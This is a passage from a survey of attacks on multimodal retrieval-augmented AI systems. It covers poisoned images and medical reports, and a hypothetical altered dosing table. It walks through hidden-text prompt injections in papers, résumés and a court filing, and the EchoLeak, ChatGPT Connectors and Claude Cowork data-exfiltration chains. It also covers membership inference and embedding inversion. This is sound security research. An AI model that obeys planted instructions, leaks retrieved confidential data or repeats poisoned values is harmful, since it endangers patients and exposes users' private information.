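The forged picture replaced a right answer with the attacker's 62.4% of the time on average (the poison override rate), and no generator's rate was below 59%. The published averages imply a poison induction rate of about 77%, so knowing the answer gave some protection, but not much.

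The researchers also sorted the questions into easy ones, which two other models could answer without a picture, and hard ones, which neither could. When a generator got an easy question wrong on its own, a genuine picture corrected it more often than a forged one misled it. On hard questions, for which people most need retrieval, the forged picture had the stronger effect.

Two features of the test may inflate the override rate. Without a picture, the model may sometimes guess the right answer, for instance when asked whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars. The prompt also included an instruction to answer from the retrieved image, so a model that relied on the image was following instructions. A hospital would probably give a similar instruction, which would make a forged guideline more dangerous.

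When the forged picture was in the prompt, changes of colour produced the attacker's answer in 86.9% of cases, changes to signs, labels and printed numbers in 78.6%, changes in the number of objects in 58.0%, and changes of position in 53.9%. The changes to signs, labels and numbers are the closest to an altered dose, but they were made to lettering in photographs, such as the name over a bar, rather than to small figures in a table.

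### Poisoned medical images and reports

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attack medical systems that retrieve earlier scans with their reports. They assume that the attacker cannot predict the questions but has a sample of similar images, which they say an attacker could obtain by querying the system. Chest X-rays look alike, so their embeddings form dense clusters. The attacker finds 40 cluster centres and plants one image near each, changing pixel values by up to 16 levels to move the image's embedding closer to the centre. Many of the X-rays that a doctor might submit will then have embeddings close to that of a planted image.

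Yang and colleagues put the false content in the report attached to each image. They say models often reject or correct blatant medical errors, so they had GPT-5 rewrite genuine reports into false versions that a radiologist might plausibly have written. GPT-5 changed "massive" to "moderate", replaced a diagnosis with another that looks similar on the image, or changed advice for an immediate CT scan to a follow-up in six months.

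The attack was tested on five VLMs, using two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue images. Planted items made up less than 1% of each knowledge base. The attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average, and the effect was larger when the retriever returned a planted item. On yes-or-no questions about one set of X-rays, GPT-5 scored 73.2 with clean retrieval, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Under attack it scored 63.5 or 66.7, depending on the retriever, and 50.0 on the questions for which a planted item was retrieved. Without retrieval it scored 61.3, so retrieving a poisoned report seems to have been worse than retrieving nothing, although the affected questions may also have been harder.

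An average loss of 8.78% could be hard to notice in daily use, because the system also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. But the test measures general damage, and the attacker could not choose which patient received a wrong answer.

*How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) tested false text, altered images and both together in a medical system, and reported that a single planted item could steer the output towards what the attacker wanted. *Medusa* (2025) alters the image that the user submits and leaves the knowledge base unchanged. The attacker has to reach the scan before it enters the system, so preventing this attack is a different security problem from screening incoming documents.

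### One altered digit in a dosing table

Most of these experiments used photographs and general-knowledge questions, and the medical ones used scans of patients. None of the studies cited here tests whether a retrieval system repeats a value that was altered in an otherwise genuine chart, table or scanned page, so the risk for documents has to be inferred.

A supplier could copy the hospital's dosing guideline, remove the decimal point from 2.5 mg with an ordinary PDF editor, and submit the file. The change would barely affect retrieval, because the headings and row labels would still match the question and the missing decimal point is too small for ColPali to resolve. A text embedding would also change very little. In this respect, the attack should work better on documents than on photographs.

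The generator would probably read the forged number about as reliably as it reads genuine ones, because the digits in a well-made forgery are just as legible. It might still flag a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but it would be less likely to flag a change from 2.5 to 5 mg. Yang and colleagues avoided blatant errors for the same reason.

Vis-Poison's way of hiding false content from text checks would work only partly for a dosing table. A caption such as "Dosing table by kidney function" would hide the false number, as the rooster's caption hid its toes. But a system that runs OCR on the page would extract "25 mg" as text, which a program could compare with a trusted list of doses.

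The biggest difference is that the genuine guideline is normally still in the knowledge base. It would score almost the same as the copy, so a system that retrieves five pages would probably return both, and the model would have to choose between 2.5 and 25. The guideline may also repeat the correct maximum dose in its summary or in a worked example, whereas a photograph of a rooster shows the number of toes in only one place. The attacker could put a later date on the copy to make it look like the new edition, or alter every passage that mentions the dose. An employee who can overwrite the original file doesn't have to compete with it. This case is closest to the conditions in which Vis-Poison succeeded.

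## Instructions hidden in documents

In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in a document so that a model follows them instead of treating them as content. For example, an attacker might plant a copy of the dosing guideline with 25 mg in place of 2.5 mg, but the model may still use the original. Adding a sentence to the copy that instructs the model to disregard every other page could make it more likely to use the copy.

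An injected instruction gives the model a command rather than false evidence, so it can change the whole answer. It can direct the model to omit the dialysis warning, conceal which page it used or, if the system can open links or search other files, send information to an outsider. A false dose affects only answers about that dose, and it has to look plausible. The injected instruction works only if the model treats it as an instruction, but a model that ignored every command in a document would still repeat a false dose. Both attacks require the retriever to return the document first.

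### Why models obey text in a document

The generator receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, including any markers the operator adds to show where a page begins and ends. Developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear in a prompt, and nothing in the usual architecture stops a model from treating a sentence on a retrieved page as an instruction. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli (2025) calls this "contextual blindness", in which the model understands the sentence but fails to separate the material it should judge from the rules for judging it.

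Older software has a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form can run as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent this by giving data a fixed format. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that no such format exists for ordinary language, where a guideline may legitimately contain an instruction such as "Do not give to patients on dialysis."

Torrielli suggests that training a model to follow instructions better may make it less secure, though his experiments do not test this. Models sometimes detect a planted command and do not follow it, but they learned this from examples, so an operator cannot count on it in every case.

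### What a person sees and what a parser extracts

Attackers usually want to hide the command from human readers, and the PDF format makes this easy. A PDF stores text with its position, font, size and colour, all of which a viewer uses to draw the page. A parser typically copies the characters and drops the colour, so white text on a white page comes out as ordinary text.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) lists four ways to hide text in a PDF: matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to about one point, placing it off the page or behind other content, and putting it in a layer that PDF viewers don't display. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Barracuda often finds four other methods in emails and web pages: HTML comments, text hidden with CSS, encoded text, and zero-width characters.

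Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the system reads the file. The entries below are based on how these programs work, not on tests.

| Text in the file | Person reading the page | PDF parser | OCR or VLM reading a page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| White on white | Sees nothing | Extracts it | Gets nothing |
| One point high, in black | Sees a speck or thin line | Extracts it | Can read it only in a very sharp image |
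| Off the page or in a hidden layer | Sees nothing | Often extracts it | Gets nothing |
| Comments and metadata | Sees them only on opening them | Extracts them if set to do so | Usually gets nothing |
| Pale grey on white | Easily misses it | Extracts it | May read it |
| Ordinary small print | Can read it | Extracts it | Can read it if the image is sharp enough |

The risk from text extraction depends on the method. A parser that copies the stored characters picks up white text, while OCR on an image of the page does not. Systems that work from page images also miss white text, unless they keep parsed text for a second search, as many do.

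Rendering the page does not remove a command that is faint or in plain view. Most people can't see text only a few levels darker than its background, but the pixel values still differ. Whether a VLM can read it depends on the size of the letters, the contrast and any compression. The gradient attacks on page images steered models with changes of 8 levels, but those changes were optimised and a pale sentence is not. If nobody at a law firm reads page 3,000 of an opponent's disclosure, an attacker can put a command there in ordinary black 10-point type.

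Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how VLMs read rendered pages. One of their detectors gives GPT-5 both the page images and the extracted text and asks what is missing from the images. It found hidden text that simpler rules overlooked, but of the 85 résumés that only this detector flagged, 44 were false alarms, often because the model reported visible text as hidden. So a VLM can miss text that is on the page, at least in long documents. The study did not test whether a VLM would obey a command that it read from an image.

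### Hidden messages to reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported hidden messages to AI reviewers in computer science preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The papers came mostly from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder. The researchers apparently expected some reviewers to upload the manuscript to a chatbot instead of reading it. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts. Most contained a one-line demand for praise or acceptance, while three outlined in detail the strengths that the review should describe.

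Some authors who hid instructions in their papers said they wanted to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Search Engine Journal reports that Lin rejected this explanation because a trap would tell the model to refuse the review, whereas these instructions asked for a positive one. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the conference ICLR now treats such instructions as research misconduct.

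The manuscripts show that people attempted this, but not that it got any paper accepted. *Publish to Perish* (2025) put one of the real messages into two papers that ICLR had rejected and had GPT-4o review them five times. The reviews still included weaknesses, which the message had asked the model to leave out. They were positive, but just as positive without the message, so the researchers could not claim it had any effect. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) had the same problem on a larger scale. Simple messages raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them.

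In a medical study published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, invisible text raised the acceptance rate in simulated peer review from 0% to between 99.2% and 100%, according to Journal Metrics. The low starting rate left room for the effect to show. *Invisible Text Injection*, a test of three commercial models in May 2025, also reached nearly 100% and found that the hidden text made the models worse at detecting scientific flaws. This reduced ability to detect flaws matters more for a hospital, where a model might overlook a contradiction between two guidelines because one of them contains a command to approve it.

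The clearest effect of hidden instructions outside a laboratory comes from the machine-learning conference ICML, which hid them in the PDFs of papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. If a reviewer gave the paper to a language model, the instructions told the model to put telltale phrases into the review (Library Learning Space, 2026). The hidden text changed reviews that people submitted. These reviews led the organisers to reject 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken the rules on AI, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

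We can't calculate a success rate from the 398 reviewers, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instructions or deleted the phrases before submitting. The organisers also didn't try to change a verdict, and a model may be more likely to add an odd phrase than to reverse its judgement. The prompts were also imperfectly hidden. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer for another conference, NeurIPS, who converted PDFs to Word files and could then see some of the prompts.

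### One hundred papers and two chatbots

Torrielli and his colleagues at the University of Turin published the largest of these experiments in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they hid instructions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. They tested five types of instruction in three positions, repeated each run five times and collected 42,000 replies.

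Two types of hidden text told the model to write a favourable or an unfavourable review. The other three, which organisers might use to catch reviewers, told it to refuse the task, insert a phrase containing Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones (a watermark), or send the user to a website. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, an earlier preprint by Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), reported lower rates in 5,600 trials. The table compares the share of replies in which the model did what the hidden text asked.

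| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT, preprint | Gemini, preprint | ChatGPT, journal | Gemini, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a favourable review | 92.9% | 85.6% | over 98% | over 98% |
| Refuse to review | 80.3% | 89.8% | over 98% | over 98% |
| Insert a watermark | 90.3% | 88.8% | 94.3% | 88.2% |

In the preprint, the hidden instruction to write an unfavourable review worked in 52.8% of ChatGPT's replies and 79% of Gemini's. Instructions near the beginning of a paper worked more often than those near the end, by 13.6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. The researchers used papers from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the human reviews used for comparison were unlikely to have been written by a chatbot. They hid the instructions as white text on a white background and uploaded the files through the ordinary web pages, as a reviewer would. Such text is invisible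 in an image of the page, so the high success rates suggest that both products passed extracted text to the model.

The rates for favourable reviews are the least informative, because models tend to praise papers anyway. Torrielli compared the tone of the manipulated reviews with that of human ones, on a scale where 1 is the most positive. ChatGPT's favourable reviews averaged 0.967, and human reviews of accepted papers averaged 0.827. But human reviews of rejected papers averaged 0.816, so tone barely differs between accepted and rejected papers. A comparison with the same chatbot's reviews of unaltered papers would be more informative. Refusals and Cyrillic watermarks are stronger evidence that the hidden instructions worked, because a chatbot is unlikely to produce them by chance.

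These rates cover only the generation step of a retrieval system, because the user gave the altered paper directly to the model. In a hospital's system, chunking may put the command and the dosing table into different passages, and the model may then receive only one of them. An attacker could respond by repeating the command throughout the file or placing it next to the table. The hospital's model would also receive four or more genuine passages along with the command, whereas the chatbots read only one document.

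### Hidden text in résumés

To measure how often people try this, Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés collected by the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Their main detector first finds text that is tiny, close to the background colour or leaves almost no marks on the rendered page. GPT-5 then judges whether someone hid the text on purpose. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

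In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained no commands, only content such as lists of skills, invented work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Commands made up 9.5% of the cases in one of the two datasets and 4.3% in the other, or about 140 résumés in all (0.07% of the total). The other cases resemble poisoning more than prompt injection, because they give the system evidence, some of which may be true. PromptArmor and PromptGuard, two detectors that look for commands in plain text, found only 7% and 5% of the hidden text in a test set.

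The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms. The researchers still call their estimate a conservative lower bound, because the detector may have missed cases. To support the estimate's accuracy, they checked a sample of 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. But a sample that small cannot rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the cleared résumés. At that rate, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 cases among the 61,151 résumés they cleared, twice as many as they flagged.

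The study's detailed results show the rate of hidden text rising and then falling, although its abstract describes hidden text as increasingly common over the past one to two years. In the longer dataset, the rate was 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter dataset, the number of cases kept growing because people submitted more résumés. The rate before 2023 shows that applicants were hiding keywords from recruiters to fool ordinary keyword searches well before language models screened applications.

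These results do not show that hidden text got anyone an interview, because the data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers did not test the attacks on a live system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden qualifications may work better than commands, since many systems sort a résumé into fields for skills and experience before scoring it, and a command fits none of these fields. They offer this only as a hypothesis, though *ResumeShield* (2026) cites it as a finding.

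Experiments with invented candidates show that injected text can affect rankings. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini ranked résumés with equal experience for an IT support job. A single candidate with injected text gained places, but the advantage shrank as more candidates used it and disappeared when most or all of them did. Equal candidates are the easiest case for an attacker because even a small effect can change their order. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) tested a harder case, in which white text had to promote a supermarket cashier over a computational linguist with a doctorate, but it used only three CVs.

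### A sanction without an effect

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a surgery group in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion with instructions in white 3-point type telling any AI model that processed the document to agree with him. The court found the text after noticing that the filing had more white space than usual, as 404 Media reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. On August 6 Judge Walter Spader Jr. barred Elliott from filing electronically but let the case proceed. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first US decision to sanction such an attack on a court.

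The attempt could not have influenced the judge, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. Spader held that this was no excuse and compared the hidden text to a lie that its intended victim never reads. Elliott called the attempt an audit of the court's systems.

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and the model ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the ruling shows that it did not follow the instructions. This single informal test doesn't contradict the rates of over 98% in the *Scientometrics* experiment, because the task and wording were different and Elliott's text was clumsy. The Dutch university magazine Cursor found that wording mattered in an equally informal test on one of the 2025 preprints. In its article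 *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, ChatGPT first condemned the hidden message, then gave a much more positive assessment of the paper when the testers changed the message slightly.

The sanction also happens to keep white text from reaching the parser. Elliott must now file on paper, and white text doesn't print, so a scan of his next motion cannot contain any. He pointed out to 404 Media that light grey text could still survive printing and scanning.

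### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In a retrieval system, software rather than a reviewer, recruiter or judge chooses which documents to give the model, so a planted document can affect someone who has never opened it. Researchers at Aim Security found such a weakness, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the four-step attack from public material but did not reproduce it.

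1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the message read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about internal work. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material and puts both into the same prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image link to its answer, with confidential details inside the link's address. Copilot normally removes links to outside websites, but its filter did not recognise the format of this one.
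4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. A security rule blocks unknown websites, so the link passes through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule permits. The request carries the details to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions had come from.

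Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, likewise lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak has therefore been demonstrated on a commercial product but is not known to have been used to steal data. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from incoming messages, which blocks the route used to send data out in step 3 but does not stop the model from following instructions in an email.

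Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about such attacks for years, sees it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He considers a system at risk when it combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. A hospital system that searches patient records and supplier leaflets meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if it also displays images from the web. Even if a system cannot send information out, a hidden instruction could still falsify an answer, and users with access can sometimes obtain confidential pages by asking questions.

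### A shared document in ChatGPT

The security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT at the Black Hat conference in 2025. The attack used Connectors, a feature that lets ChatGPT search services such as Google Drive and Gmail. The attacker hides instructions in a Google document in white, 1-point type, then adds the document to the victim's Drive by sharing it. The victim later asks ChatGPT for something harmless, such as a summary of a recent meeting. When ChatGPT retrieves the document, it also reads the hidden instructions to search the Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use to access other services) and send them out inside a web address.

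*An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, from The Decoder, describes an attack that made the model run a new search for something the user had never asked about, whereas EchoLeak extracted information that Copilot had already gathered. The damage from the Google Doc attack was limited because it could transfer only small amounts of text, not whole documents. OpenAI quickly blocked the specific method, but the underlying approach remained possible, according to the article.

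In January 2026 another security company, PromptArmor, got past the size limit in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for working with files on the user's computer. Hidden text in a Word file made the model upload the largest file it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload succeeded because the system allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, much as EchoLeak had used a permitted Microsoft service. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, but gives no success rate.

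All three were demonstrations by security researchers. In October 2026, Barracuda described a real phishing campaign whose emails carried hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant alongside the usual lure for the human reader. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could present it as urgent. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

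## Disclosure of confidential documents

A person with an account on the system can learn whether a particular document is in the collection, and sometimes its contents, just by asking questions, without the planted instructions that EchoLeak required. An intruder who copies the index can partly reconstruct the indexed pages without asking any questions.

### When the presence of a document is the secret

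Membership inference tests whether a given item is in a collection. The attacker already has a copy of the item and learns whether the collection has it too. For example, an insurer with an applicant's X-ray could query a cancer clinic's system. If the system has the same X-ray, the applicant was probably a patient there. A company could also submit an internal memo to a document platform that it shares with opposing lawyers, to find out whether an employee has leaked the memo. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that the mere presence of an internal policy or business record in a collection can reveal sensitive business information.

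Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, tested this attack on collections of captioned images. The attacker submits an image and asks whether any retrieved image is the same one, perhaps in altered form. CLIP finds the 20 most similar stored images, and a reranker keeps five. The VLM receives these five along with the attacker's image and question, and answers "yes" or "no".

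Half of the test pictures were in the collection. The ranges below cover three open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column gives results for a separate attack in which the attacker asks for the stored caption.

| Collection | Stored images recognised | "Yes" answers that were right | Caption returned word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images (ROCOv2) | 81–91% | 99–100% | 38–45% |
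| Web photographs (Conceptual Captions) | 90–100% | 98–100% | 47–84% |
| Several views of similar objects (MRAG-Bench) | 94–100% | 82–99% | 70–80% |
| Pokémon drawings | 100% | 83–99% | 68–74% |

The attack works because the retriever almost always finds an identical picture, which makes the VLM's comparison easy. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters recognised only 0.2% of the stored radiology images, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 90%, so better models may make this leak worse.

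A "yes" is less reliable when few of the submitted pictures are in the collection. On radiology images, one of the models, InternVL3.5, recognised 82% of stored pictures and gave a false "yes" for about 0.7% of the others. At these rates, if an insurer submitted 1,000 scans and the clinic had 10 of them, the insurer would get about eight correct matches and seven false ones. The test collections were small, with roughly 600 to 2,500 images, and contained no document pages.

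### Altered copies and hidden objects

A hospital may crop or compress images before storing them, so Al-Lawati and Wang changed the stored copies in six ways: cropping, converting to grey, blurring, covering a small rectangle, adding noise, and rotating or flipping. They measured success with F1, which combines the first two rates in the table into a score from 0 to 1. On the web photographs, the average F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.96, and rotation reduced it most.

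Rotation mainly impaired the VLM. With rotated Pokémon drawings, CLIP still retrieved the right image 91.5% of the time, but two of the three models recognised fewer than half of the stored images. Rotation is a weak defence because an attacker can rotate their own copy and try again. Rotated scans could also make the system less useful to doctors.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a less direct question in *MrM*. The attacker blacks out an object in the picture and asks the system what is missing. If the original is in the collection, the retriever can supply it and the VLM can name the object. The attacker repeats the question until the answer is right, then does the same with other objects. If the picture is stored and each attempt succeeds with probability p, identifying K objects takes K/p attempts on average, or eight for four objects at p = 0.5. Needing 16 or more would then happen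 less than 2% of the time, so an attacker who needed that many would conclude that the picture isn't in the collection.

The test used eight commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5, with 5,000 pictures from Flickr or COCO in the knowledge base. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of absent pictures as stored, the attack identified 59–75% of the stored Flickr pictures and 21–57% of the COCO ones. Attackers who tested ten pictures together, either all stored or all absent, could distinguish the two cases almost perfectly with most models. The attack still worked well on stored pictures that had been flipped, cropped, blurred or turned grey if the attacker applied the same changes to their own copy.

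In *MrM*, asking directly whether the picture was among the retrieved ones worked poorly, scoring 52–72%, where 50% is guessing. Direct questions worked very well for Al-Lawati and Wang. One reason for the difference may be that the systems in *MrM* were instructed not to reveal what was in the knowledge base. But Al-Lawati and Wang also tried a similar instruction, and none of their models refused. The models and the wording of the questions differed too, so the studies don't show which attack is stronger.

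Neither study used document pages. *MrM*'s method might work well on them, since an attacker with a copy of a settlement could black out the amount and ask the system to supply it. Attacks on text already work similarly, by asking about details that only the document would reveal. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) claims that such an attack needs just five questions.

### Hiding membership

Models can't yet reliably screen questions for signs of an attack. Al-Lawati and Wang asked five models to judge each of their two attack prompts. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged the request for a caption, but none of the five flagged the membership question, which looks like an ordinary request to compare pictures.

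Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system adds randomness so that no single document has much influence on the output. In its basic form, for any possible output y and any two collections D and D′ that differ by one document,

P(y from D) ≤ e^ε × P(y from D′)

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, one document can change the probability of an output by at most about 11%. At ε = 10, one document can change that probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak. Real attacks may still be much less successful than this limit allows.

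*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of protections for RAG, of which 110 covered only text. In one study, a differentially private index reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to guessing, and lowered the system's accuracy on its task by 2.6%. Another, Private-RAG, keeps ε near 10 over hundreds of questions by permanently withdrawing a document once its privacy budget runs out. This rule would work poorly in a hospital, where it could remove the most frequently consulted records. At much stricter settings, with ε between 0.01 and 0.05, a method that adds noise during generation made the model's text unusable.

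### Captions and passages in answers

Once attackers know that a picture is stored, they can ask for its caption, which in a hospital might be the radiologist's report. Al-Lawati and Wang extracted the exact caption for 38–45% of radiology images. The reranker accidentally limited the leak because it compared the submitted picture with stored captions and discarded the matching entry about 40% of the time. Without the reranker, the extraction rate rose to 54–78%.

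Even when the matching entry was missing, the model often returned another picture's caption word for word. With patient records, that would disclose a different person's report.

Giving the model 20 entries instead of five raised the rate from 45% to 70% for Qwen2.5-VL but lowered it from 41% to 34% for InternVL3.5. The paper describes a consistent increase, but its figures do not support this. Larger collections reduced the leak because they contained more similar images.

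Text systems can also repeat whole passages. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that extracted retrieved text from nine open models and 25 custom GPTs within two queries. Even if copied passages are removed from answers, a model can still disclose the facts by paraphrasing them.

*Protection Is Not One Event* tested a filter that removes any run of eight words matching a protected source. The test used 192 Wikipedia and scientific documents, with three facts to recover from each. With the model Qwen3-8B, the filter eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens or more. An attacker recovered only 3.3% of the facts after one question, but 48.3% after three, adapting each new question to the previous reply. A test with one question would therefore have made the filter look almost perfect. Only 11 of the 118 studies in the review let the attacker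 adapt over several questions.

Stricter limits can make answers much worse. In one study from the review, discarding passages that were not close enough to the question reduced copying but also lowered overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) from 0.39 to 0.13. In another, removing names and other identifying details reduced retrieval recall by up to 35%. A filter that blocked English requests for private data still let through 7.5% of leaks in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili, a serious gap for a hospital with multilingual staff.

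### Rebuilding pages from stored vectors

Embedding inversion reconstructs document content from the vectors stored in an index. The attacker needs the vectors themselves, not just query access, and might get them by working for the company that hosts the database or from a stolen backup. An operator may protect the index less carefully than the PDFs because people cannot read the vectors directly.

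For text, a program called Vec2Text starts with a guess and revises it repeatedly until its embedding is close to the stored one. Its developers recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Results are weaker on material unlike the program's training data. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from 98 Wikipedia biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of medical shorthand. The attack may have failed on those notes mainly because it was not trained on such material, rather than because medical embeddings are safe.

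Page-image retrievers that store one embedding per patch keep far more information than a single embedding does. Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B stores an average of 1,241 vectors of 320 numbers per page, or about 397,000 numbers, while the single CLIP embedding in *Ghost Vectors* has 1,024. The index also normally keeps the patches in order. A single embedding can still identify a person. In *Ghost Vectors*, a classifier matched face embeddings to the right person 99% of the time, but it did not reconstruct the faces.

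Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, redrew pages from their stored vectors. They trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors. The generator starts with random noise and, over 50 steps, turns it into a page that fits the stored vectors. They tested it on 2,000 pages from ViDoRe V3. The table gives the share of words that OCR could recover from the redrawn page, and how often the retriever ranked the original first among 19,252 pages when given the redrawn page as a query.

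| What the attacker uses | Words recovered | Original ranked first | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most similar public page | 23.4% | 19.9% | n/a |
| Ordinary index | 47.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Shuffled vectors | 8.4% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Shuffled vectors, order restored | 23.1% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Vectors merged 3 to 1 | 7.6% | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| Vectors merged 9 to 1 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 97.8% |

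The first row is the baseline, because pages of the same kind share many words. In a statistical table that the researchers picked as an example, the redrawn page had 59 of 60 numbers right. The remaining number was −53 instead of 58, and an attacker could not be sure which number was wrong.

Shuffling the patch vectors does not reduce search quality because MaxSim looks for the best patch wherever it is stored. But each vector also contains traces of its position, and a second model used them to restore much of the order. Merging similar vectors worked better and reduced search quality by at most 2.2%. But the researchers did not try to recover the positions of merged vectors, so a stronger attack might succeed.

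Keeping the retriever's name secret would not help much, because the attack identified the right retriever among 13 public ones every time from one page's vectors. The choice of retriever does affect how much text leaks. With ColQwen3.5-4.5B, the redrawn pages contained only 7.9% of the words, although the original still ranked first 70.2% of the time. Liu, Zhang and Xiao could not tell which property of that retriever made it leak less, and the two retrievers they compared belong to the same family.

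Encryption can protect the index while leaving it searchable. One method scrambles the vectors but preserves the distances between them. In a text study cited in *Protection Is Not One Event*, this method reduced the overlap between the text Vec2Text reconstructed and the original from 83 to 12 on the 100-point BLEU scale. The method does not stop the generator from quoting a page after an authorised search.

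### Deleted pages

Deleting a document may not remove its vectors. Many vector databases only mark the entry as deleted, because removing it would disrupt the links that make the search fast. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records in ChromaDB, a widely used database. Ordinary queries no longer returned them, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the file on disk. A patient's record could therefore survive in the index, and in old backups, after the hospital has confirmed its deletion.

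One proposed defence is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key on deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced recovery of personal details to zero. It works only if the key is completely erased. Deleting the key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it on disk, so the personal details may still be recoverable.

### Pages that reach the wrong colleague

Employees can see confidential pages without any attack if the system applies permissions badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who is allowed to open claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The easiest design to build checks permissions after the search, but by then the search has returned claim 4472, and only the permission check keeps it from the model.

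A study cited in *Protection Is Not One Event* found that systems that filter results after the search exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested the memory of AI agents, found that no forbidden item reached the model with this design. The results probably differ because the first study counted exposure before the filter and the second counted it after.

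Checking permissions before ranking avoids the problem and need not reduce accuracy. In the agent study, this approach retrieved the permitted evidence as often as filtering after ranking did. Recall was about 30 percentage points higher than with no checks, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. In another test, enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

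These checks depend on correct permission labels. When 12.5% of documents in the *Protection Is Not One Event* test had no label and the system treated them as open, copied passages appeared in 9.4–12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would prevent this but hide some of them from people entitled to see them. A multimodal system has more labels that could be wrong, because one page may produce an image, OCR text and several figure captions, each stored as a separate entry.

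Permissions also change after indexing. If a lawyer leaves a case because of a conflict of interest, the system must update the permissions copied into every index entry from that case or check the lawyer's current rights in the original document store at each query. Checking at each query adds some delay, but copied permissions can go out of date. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, adds that cached answers can reach unauthorised users later, so these answers need the same checks.

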